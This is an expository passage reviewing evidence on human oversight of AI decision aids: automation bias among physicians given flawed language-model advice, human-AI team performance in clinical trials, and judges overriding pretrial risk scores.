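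Training in AI is the other obvious protection, and the EU's AI Act relies on it by requiring overseers to be competent and aware of automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

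Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on each of those cases. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

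The trial shows that the course did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial also had no group working without AI, according to its registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but we can't tell from the trial whether they did worse than they would have with no advice.

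A follow-up trial suggests that trained physicians miss errors they could catch. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of the cases. Physicians who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

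### Noticing that the system has failed

An overseer can reject one bad output after another without concluding that the system has broken down. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested whether 48 physicians would notice individual errors and whether they would notice that the system itself was failing. The researchers cut the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. According to Neely's summary of the results in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Even in the last block, when the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, the physicians did not reliably override the AI.

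Only 12.5% of them, or six people, volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so.

If the AI was wrong every time in the last block and the physicians were right in 58% of cases, they must have rejected its answer more often than not. Yet most did not report a change. They may have blamed themselves for the disagreements, which would fit the falling confidence of those who answered first. A safety officer who relies on doctors to report that the software has deteriorated could therefore find out late, even as overrides accumulate in the log.

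Answering first did not help the physicians overall. In the last block, those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. First answers had not become less accurate, so some physicians probably gave up correct ones. With about 24 people in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain.

The experiment tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most clinical software does. A slow decline would presumably be harder to notice, so these results may overestimate how quickly doctors would report one.

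### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu responded to the trial by Qazi and colleagues by arguing that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the effect is not specific to automation. Doctors also get wrong suggestions from people. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* that general practitioners commonly name a suspected diagnosis when they refer a patient. Earlier studies suggest that an inaccurate suggested diagnosis can cause errors in the next doctor's reasoning.

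The trial can't show whether doctors defer to AI in particular or are misled by any wrong suggestion, because both of its groups received AI advice and either explanation predicts that the group with flawed advice will do worse. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give doctors identical wrong advice and tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. Doctors who were told it came from an AI should do worse if the first explanation is right, and the label should make no difference if the second is. A third group given no advice would show how much the wrong advice hurt performance overall.

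Gaube and colleagues had already run most of this comparison with their chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half of the doctors that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists and other doctors both did much worse with inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. Doctors' stated trust in AI is evidently a poor guide to how they use its output. Each doctor saw only two cases with inaccurate advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label.

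Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists deferred less to AI than to other radiologists. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes that the first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had drawn around suspicious areas, and in half of the cases they were told which it was. When the first read was wrong, the odds that the second reader would overturn it were about twice as high if the AI had made it.

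Part of this scepticism comes from the kinds of error the AI made. It raised many false alarms over benign calcium deposits, which a radiologist can often dismiss. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large calcifications but only 21% of those over benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, and apparently none that a human had marked. The AI and the human first readers had each found about 84% of the cancers. After the second reading, the share was 85% when the AI had gone first and 91% when a human had. The second readers were more willing to overrule the AI than a human, whether or not it was right. The AI's maker, Hera-MI, is among the study's affiliations, though this result is unfavourable to its product.

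Outside medicine, the label can have the opposite effect. The Greek teachers, for example, corrected an overly harsh grade less fully when they thought an AI had given it. Together, these studies support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the main point, that wrong advice does a lot of harm under either label, while the label has a smaller effect that changes direction from task to task. But none of the studies compared a language model's advice with the same text from a colleague. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that fluent, confident prose could make doctors more likely to accept errors.

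Even if a wrong suggestion does the same harm whether it comes from an AI or a colleague, AI could still cause more harm in total. Gaube et al. observe that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague's opinion. Software can show them its answer before they have looked. It can also do this for every patient, and give the same wrong answer to every doctor in the hospital.

### When errors are rare

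Researchers plant so many errors because experiments with realistic error rates would be impractically long. If an AI were wrong on 2% of mammograms, a radiologist would have to read 600 of them to see the 12 errors that Dratsch and colleagues put in 40, which would take five hours at half a minute each. Missed cancers are even rarer, since only about three in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. If an AI missed one in ten of those cancers, a study would need about 47,000 women to include 14 missed cancers, as the English study did.

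Rare targets are generally harder to find. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

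Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed only 12% of the same cancers. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the settings. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have led them to miss fewer cancers there.

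An AI error is also a rare target, and by this reasoning radiologists would miss more of them in practice than in experiments where 30% of the advice is wrong. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on watchfulness for safety. The step from rare cancers to rare AI errors is still an inference, though, and some findings point the other way:

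- Rarity does not always matter. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports a search for lesions in which neither experts nor novices missed more of the rare ones, possibly because the task was easy. A glaring AI error might stand out however seldom it occurs.
- A good record does not always make people careless. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents accepted no more wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones than without it. A short run in an experiment is a weak imitation of months with reliable software, however.
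- Frequent errors can unsettle the overseer, as in the heart-sound experiment, so physicians might hold their ground better against a single mistake by a good system.

If developers improve an AI by eliminating its obvious errors first, the errors that remain will tend to fall on cases that people also find difficult. The English screening readers, for instance, wrongly called back 79% of the cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, even though they read them without AI. An overseer who pays full attention may still get such cases wrong.

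Evans and colleagues' method could test this directly. They gave the planted cases fictitious names and blocked them from the official reports, and no radiologist reported spotting one. A hospital could plant similar cases with a wrong AI output attached, and compare how often radiologists catch the error at work and in the laboratory. The study would be slow, since nine months of work by 14 radiologists gave Evans and colleagues only one clinical reading of each of the 50 cancers.

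## Does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

Wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but most advice from a good system is right, and right advice can correct their mistakes. Whether AI helps overall depends on which effect is larger, and on whether clinicians using AI are compared with clinicians alone or with the AI alone. Suppose radiologists get 80% of CT scans right unaided, the software alone gets 90% right, and radiologists who use the software get 86% right. Using the software makes the radiologists six points more accurate, but they are still four points less accurate than the software alone.

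If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, the hospital mainly needs to know whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. But the usual argument for human oversight is that the radiologist improves on the software. A rise from 80% to 86% when radiologists use the software is no evidence of that, because it doesn't compare them with the software alone.

### The average over many experiments

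*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses a separate term for each comparison. Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than a person alone. Human–AI synergy, as in the Dagstuhl framework, means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The radiologists in the example show augmentation without synergy.

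Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they converted each one to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If radiologists' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would be a difference of five points.

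| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the stronger of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the stronger of the two would have done alone. The pair did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

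Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

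The gain over unaided people is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of the same analysis, reports statistical tests suggesting that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people. It found no sign of a similar bias for synergy.

The analysis is only partly about medicine. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or paid online workers, and the tasks included predicting house prices and writing code. The type of participant made no significant difference to the result. The experiments had all appeared by mid-2023, before most of the language models that doctors now use. If the pattern in the table holds, stronger AI should help clinicians more, but they should find it harder to improve on what the AI does alone.

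The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. The average synergy in those conditions was slightly positive (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 elsewhere, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

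The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Synergy averaged +0.30 if participants learned the right answers and −0.31 if they didn't. An explanation may help mainly when people can check whether the AI was right. However, none of the studies randomised this feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Clinicians would also find such feedback hard to get.

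### Reviews of clinical studies

Reviews restricted to medicine reach similar conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, which fits the pattern in the general analysis because junior clinicians are more likely to perform worse than the AI. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

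There is much less evidence on language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones, only two of which could be used to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were right an estimated 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too imprecise to show whether language models helped or hurt.

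In two studies that scored diagnosis or management more broadly, the average gain was clearer, at 4.9 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Across three studies, the model saved clinicians no time on average. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model by itself.

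AI can be worth using even when it doesn't make a clinician more accurate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which staff screened cancer patients' records for clinical trials. Staff with AI were as accurate as staff who reviewed the charts manually, and took much less time.

### Trials of doctors with language models

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published an early randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to a general-purpose language model did not significantly improve physicians' performance over conventional resources alone. In a later trial, Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 did improve physicians' plans for managing patients. Current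 models are several generations ahead of GPT-4, so these trials are mainly of historical interest.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a much newer model in a trial from April 2026. The 100 cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors write to specialists for advice. The participants were 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The order of the conditions varied.

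Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. An AI grader matched each plan to their ratings and combined two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the specialists considered appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both measures gave more weight to actions where a mistake could do more harm, with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one.

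Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. They still scored below the leading models working alone, so the trial found augmentation but not synergy.

Many physicians with access to the AI used it little. They sent GPT-5.4 at least one message in 222 cases, and those cases came from only 72 of the 101 physicians. When Wu and colleagues regrouped the answers by whether the physician had used AI, the advantage of AI grew. But that larger gap may not be the true benefit of using AI, because physicians with access chose whether to use it. Those who did may have been more thorough or had different kinds of cases. The comparison group also included every answer from the condition that banned AI.

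The randomised comparison avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of offering AI, not of using it. The effect of offering it may be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, since some of its doctors will also ignore the AI.

Bergamaschi and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, ran a smaller study in which physicians could not overlook the AI's advice. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 fictional patients, one physician per patient. They wrote each plan without AI, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their plan. A second Gemini model graded each plan against guidance from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. A plan counted as adherent if it matched the guidance or was an acceptable alternative.

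Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The gain was larger for cases that would normally go to a specialist (30% to 60%) than for ordinary clinic cases (61% to 74%). But the same grader rated 163 of the AI's own 200 plans (81.5%) as adherent, so the physicians would have scored higher by submitting the AI's plans unchanged.

Several features of the study make both gaps uncertain:

- There was no group that revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case.
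- The researchers had calibrated the grader on AI-written plans and had not separately validated it on plans by physicians.
- The grading may reward exhaustive lists, whereas physicians tend to write short notes about what matters most.

Bergamaschi and colleagues say their study doesn't show whether AI outperforms primary care physicians. It is better evidence that advice can improve a physician's written plan, especially outside the physician's usual field.

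In both studies the AI was the stronger partner, and the pair did worse than the AI alone even though the task was to produce an open-ended plan. Pairs should do relatively well on this kind of task. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average synergy of +0.19 when people created something and −0.27 when they chose from a set of options, although the positive figure was not statistically significant.

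### How a pair gains, and how it wastes the gain

A clinician with AI can do better than either alone only if the two make different mistakes or one has information that the other lacks. The radiologists from the start of this section get 80 of 100 scans right unaided, and the software gets 90 right. The table below shows one way their mistakes could differ.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
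|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right unaided | 74 | 6 |
| Radiologist wrong unaided | 16 | 4 |

Suppose each scan has only two possible answers and the radiologist changes an answer only when the software disagrees. The two disagree on 22 scans. A radiologist who always knew which to believe would get 96 right, which is better than either alone. One who settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would get about 85 right, five more than without the software, despite having shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. So if clinicians do better with AI than without it, that is very weak evidence that they are reviewing its output well.

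The assisted radiologists in the example got 86 scans right, barely better than the coin. They might have accepted the software's answer on 9 of the 16 scans where only the software was right, and kept their own on 3 of the 6 where only they were right. They would then have lost seven correct answers by ignoring good advice and three by accepting bad advice. By the break-even rule, their review would do more harm than good, because it would correct three of the software's errors and add seven. To beat the software, they would have to choose the right answer in at least 17 of the 22 disagreements.

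Clinicians and AI make different mistakes in practice. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which combinations of human experts and AI models were the most accurate. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgments statistically. A statistical rule can weigh the two judgments consistently, while a clinician who disagrees with the AI has to decide each time which of them is wrong.

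The physicians and the AI in the trial by Wu and colleagues also differed in useful ways. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added all its recommendations to their plans, without sorting the good from the bad, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and the AI's advice.

This result is weaker evidence about patient care than it seems, because the scoring favours long plans. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors on these cases were omissions, and the obvious way to reduce omissions is to add recommendations. The specialists rated only medical harm to the patient, so unnecessary cost did little to lower a plan's score. In practice, a doctor who ordered everything either partner thought of would send many patients for tests they didn't need.

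Ignoring good advice seems to have hurt the physicians' plans in the guideline study more than accepting bad advice did. At least 23 final plans fell short of the guidance even though the AI had shown the physician a plan that met it. Only six plans got a lower rating after the physician saw the AI's advice. In one case, a physician rightly rejected a suggestion to start thyroid medication before a confirmatory test.

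Clinicians had the opposite problem in experiments with planted errors, where they accepted too much of the AI's advice. The difference may be mostly due to how often the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, clinicians have four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to accept bad advice.

Another AI, like a clinician, may make different mistakes from the first AI. Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's plans, and results were 2.6 percentage points better when the models came from different companies than when a model reviewed its own work. Not every combination helped, and the last reviewer had to be a strong model. A hospital that wants a second opinion on an AI's plan could compare its doctors with another AI, which would be a harder test for the doctors than a comparison with the first AI alone. However, accuracy on written cases is only part of the argument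 for removing the clinician.

### What a written case leaves out

In both studies, the physicians worked from a written case, or vignette, in which someone had already chosen the facts to include. The guideline study also supplied examination findings and baseline test results. Wu and colleagues added clarifying details so that the cases would contain enough information to interpret. At the bedside, much of a clinician's job is collecting those facts, such as by deciding what to ask and noticing when a patient is short of breath.

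In a vignette, the clinician and the AI read the same text, so neither has private information and the second source of synergy is gone. The clinician can contribute only knowledge and reasoning, where current AI is strongest. The vignette also gives the AI a complete and accurate history, which it might not get in a clinic. Both effects probably make the AI alone look better, relative to a clinician with AI, than it would in practice. We don't know by how much, and AI systems that interview patients themselves could narrow this difference between vignettes and practice.

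Vignettes also provide little evidence about whether a plan is practical. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues in real primary care clinics, in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. They also cite Aran and colleagues, who found that language models recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at a higher projected cost. An AI that lists every reasonable test may score well against a rubric and still give poor advice to a patient who can't afford the tests or doesn't want them.

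*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance, not outcomes for patients or health systems. Agweyu and colleagues (2026) did measure patient outcomes, in a primary care trial that randomised groups of patients or clinicians. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, AI support improved the clinicians' documentation and treatment plans but did not significantly reduce the share of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, or the improved parts of the plans may have made little difference within two weeks.

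## What happens when judges and caseworkers can override a risk score?

A judge's override of a risk score is much harder to check than a radiologist's override of CT software. A later scan can usually show whether there was a bleed, but the judge is disagreeing with a forecast about the next few months of someone's life. Even so, most field data on overrides come from criminal courts, which record both the recommendation and the decision.

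### How a pretrial risk score works

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. Some defendants leave on a promise to return, which courts call release on own recognizance. Others must first deposit money as cash bail, and those who can't pay stay in jail. These hearings typically last two to five minutes (Esthappan, 2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*).

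Many courts give judges a risk score. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose developers used about 750,000 past cases to build it, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). The PSA is AI only in a loose sense, since a clerk could calculate the score by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on AI and judges, *Man and Machine* (2026), found that most courtroom risk tools are of this older statistical kind. They could identify only one in real use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

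The PSA uses nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender. It uses these facts to predict separately whether the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offence.

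A 21-year-old, for example, might be arrested for shoplifting with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

| Fact | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
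| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Final score | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places this defendant, with scores of 4 and 5, at risk level 4 of 5, for which the city recommends release with intensive supervision. If the charge had been violent, the third column would have reached 4 points and triggered a flag. The flag would have raised the risk level by one, to 5, for which the city recommends a detention hearing.

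Each jurisdiction must develop its own table before using the PSA, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*. The points summarise past data, but where to draw the line between release and a detention hearing is a policy choice. A judge who overrides the recommendation may therefore be disagreeing with the prediction or with the policy.

The predictions are wrong often enough that judges can have good reason to disagree with them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that measured how well each one ranks people by risk. For a randomly chosen pair of released defendants, one who got into trouble and one who didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

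### Why nobody can simply count the errors

Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, releasing 80 defendants and detaining 20. Of the 80, 12 miss a court date or are arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. If the judge had followed the risk score, he or she would also have released 80 defendants, but ten of them would have been among the 20 who were detained.

According to the records, 4 of the ten people whom only the judge would release committed misconduct. Following the score would have avoided those 4 cases, but it would also have released ten people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how many of them would have committed misconduct. The score's total would be 10 cases if 2 of them had, which is fewer than the judge's 12, and 14 if 6 of them had, which is more. The total could be anything from 8 to 18.

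Released people with the same scores may be a poor guide to what the ten detained people would have done. If 20% of those released committed misconduct, the estimate for the ten would be 2. But the judge may have detained them for a reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, in which case they were more dangerous than their scores suggest, or the judge may have reacted to something irrelevant, in which case they weren't. This is called the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

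One solution relies on some courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see 11%. Extending that trend in a straight line suggests that if judges released everyone with a low score, including the people whom most judges detain, they would see misconduct from about 12%. This estimate depends on the trend continuing, so it is most reliable where some judges already release nearly everyone.

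Another solution is a trial that shows the score to the judge in a random half of cases. If there are 1,000 cases in each half, the number of people who would behave well if released is about the same in both, although nobody knows what it is. If the judge releases 600 such people without the score and 620 with it, showing the score has spared about 20 people a needless restriction. A trial can therefore measure how the score changes the number of errors a judge makes without measuring the total. For decisions made by the score alone, the trial gives only a range, like the 8 to 18 above, and the range is narrower when the judge usually agrees with the score.

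### Most judges did worse than the score, and a few did better

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied randomly assigned judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

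A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because more defendants are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however many the judge releases, so only a judge who releases different people can do better or worse.

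On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides by tossing a coin.

The better judges were similar to the rest in age, politics and years on the bench, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Experience also did not predict which doctors resisted wrong advice about X-rays. Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably lies in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

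To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the extra information helped the better judges, whereas what the weaker judges added to the recorded facts was mostly noise. For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

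In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. The study covered only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the better group has about six people. That is enough to show that some judges can improve on an algorithm, but it is weak evidence about what kind of judge does.

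The comparison also leaves out judges who never saw a score, so we can't tell from weak overrides whether the court was better off before it had the algorithm. A trial is more useful for answering that question.

### Two randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and its recommendation. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests and compared decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone.

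Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with it slightly more often but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judge's decisions, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed misconduct without it. This gap was especially clear for non-white defendants. The rate of the opposite error, giving a signature bond to someone who then committed misconduct, did not differ significantly.

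Here too, the better option depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge over the PSA if a needless bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For new violent arrests, they favour the judge if a needless bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as an arrest. Below those ratios, the data don't show which is better, and they didn't favour the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

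This seems to contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. The two studies cover different places and tools, and they also make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their comparison tests how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA's recommendations as the county had set them. Without seeing the PSA, the judge required cash bail in 25% of cases, while the PSA recommended it in 37%. A stricter rule will restrict more harmless people even if it ranks defendants equally well. In signal detection terms, the mid-Atlantic study is about sensitivity, while the Dane County result may mostly reflect the threshold.

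A related trial in four Utah counties shows how much depends on the judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes 9,855 first arrests, with judges receiving the PSA for only some of them. The table gives the share of all cases in which the judge agreed with the recommendation or departed from it.

| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
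|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended the lenient option in roughly 65% of cases in both Wisconsin and Utah. It looks harsh in Wisconsin and lenient in Utah because the judges differ. Without the PSA, the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, chose the lenient option in 75% of cases, and the Utah judges did so in 18%. Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with it by about six percentage points in each place. Even then, Utah judges set cash bail for 72% of the people the PSA recommended releasing.

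Among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, in the half where judges did not see it, 9.8% of those the judge released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. This difference is hard to interpret. The judges may have spotted people who were riskier than their scores, but cash bail may itself have led to new arrests, for instance if someone lost a job after a few weeks in jail. Time in jail also leaves less time in which to be arrested again, so the raw 14.0% could understate the risk these people would have posed if released.

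The Utah trial offers another way around selective labels. The judges decide from a file, with no hearing, and the researchers obtained almost everything in it, including the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. They can compare defendants whose files look alike but who received different decisions. The comparison works only if nothing outside the file affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. That assumption would be hard to believe in an ordinary courtroom, where the judge can see and hear the defendant.

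### What a recommendation changes

A recommendation can influence a judge even when it contains no new information. Kentucky judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the state made no such recommendation.

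Lenient decisions for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups rose by about 50%. Part of that rise may have come from a rule introduced at the same time that required judges to consider the predictions. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious to any judge.

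Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges face for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime takes the blame, but if the state recommended the release, whoever designed the recommendation shares it. Blame in this sense is separate from legal responsibility. This theory predicts the pattern in the data, whereas a theory in which judges respond only to new information about risk does not. But judges may also have followed the recommendation because they took it for official policy, which would produce much the same pattern.

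The change was large relative to a low starting point. An earlier study of the same policy by Megan Stevenson found that 90% of defendants qualified for immediate release without payment, but the rate of such releases rose only to 35% and then fell back towards its old level (summarised in Green and Chen, 2019, *Disparate Interactions*).

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify stricter decisions when they faced heavy caseloads or public scrutiny. So when a log shows a judge agreeing with a high score, the judge may already have made the decision and cited the score to justify it.

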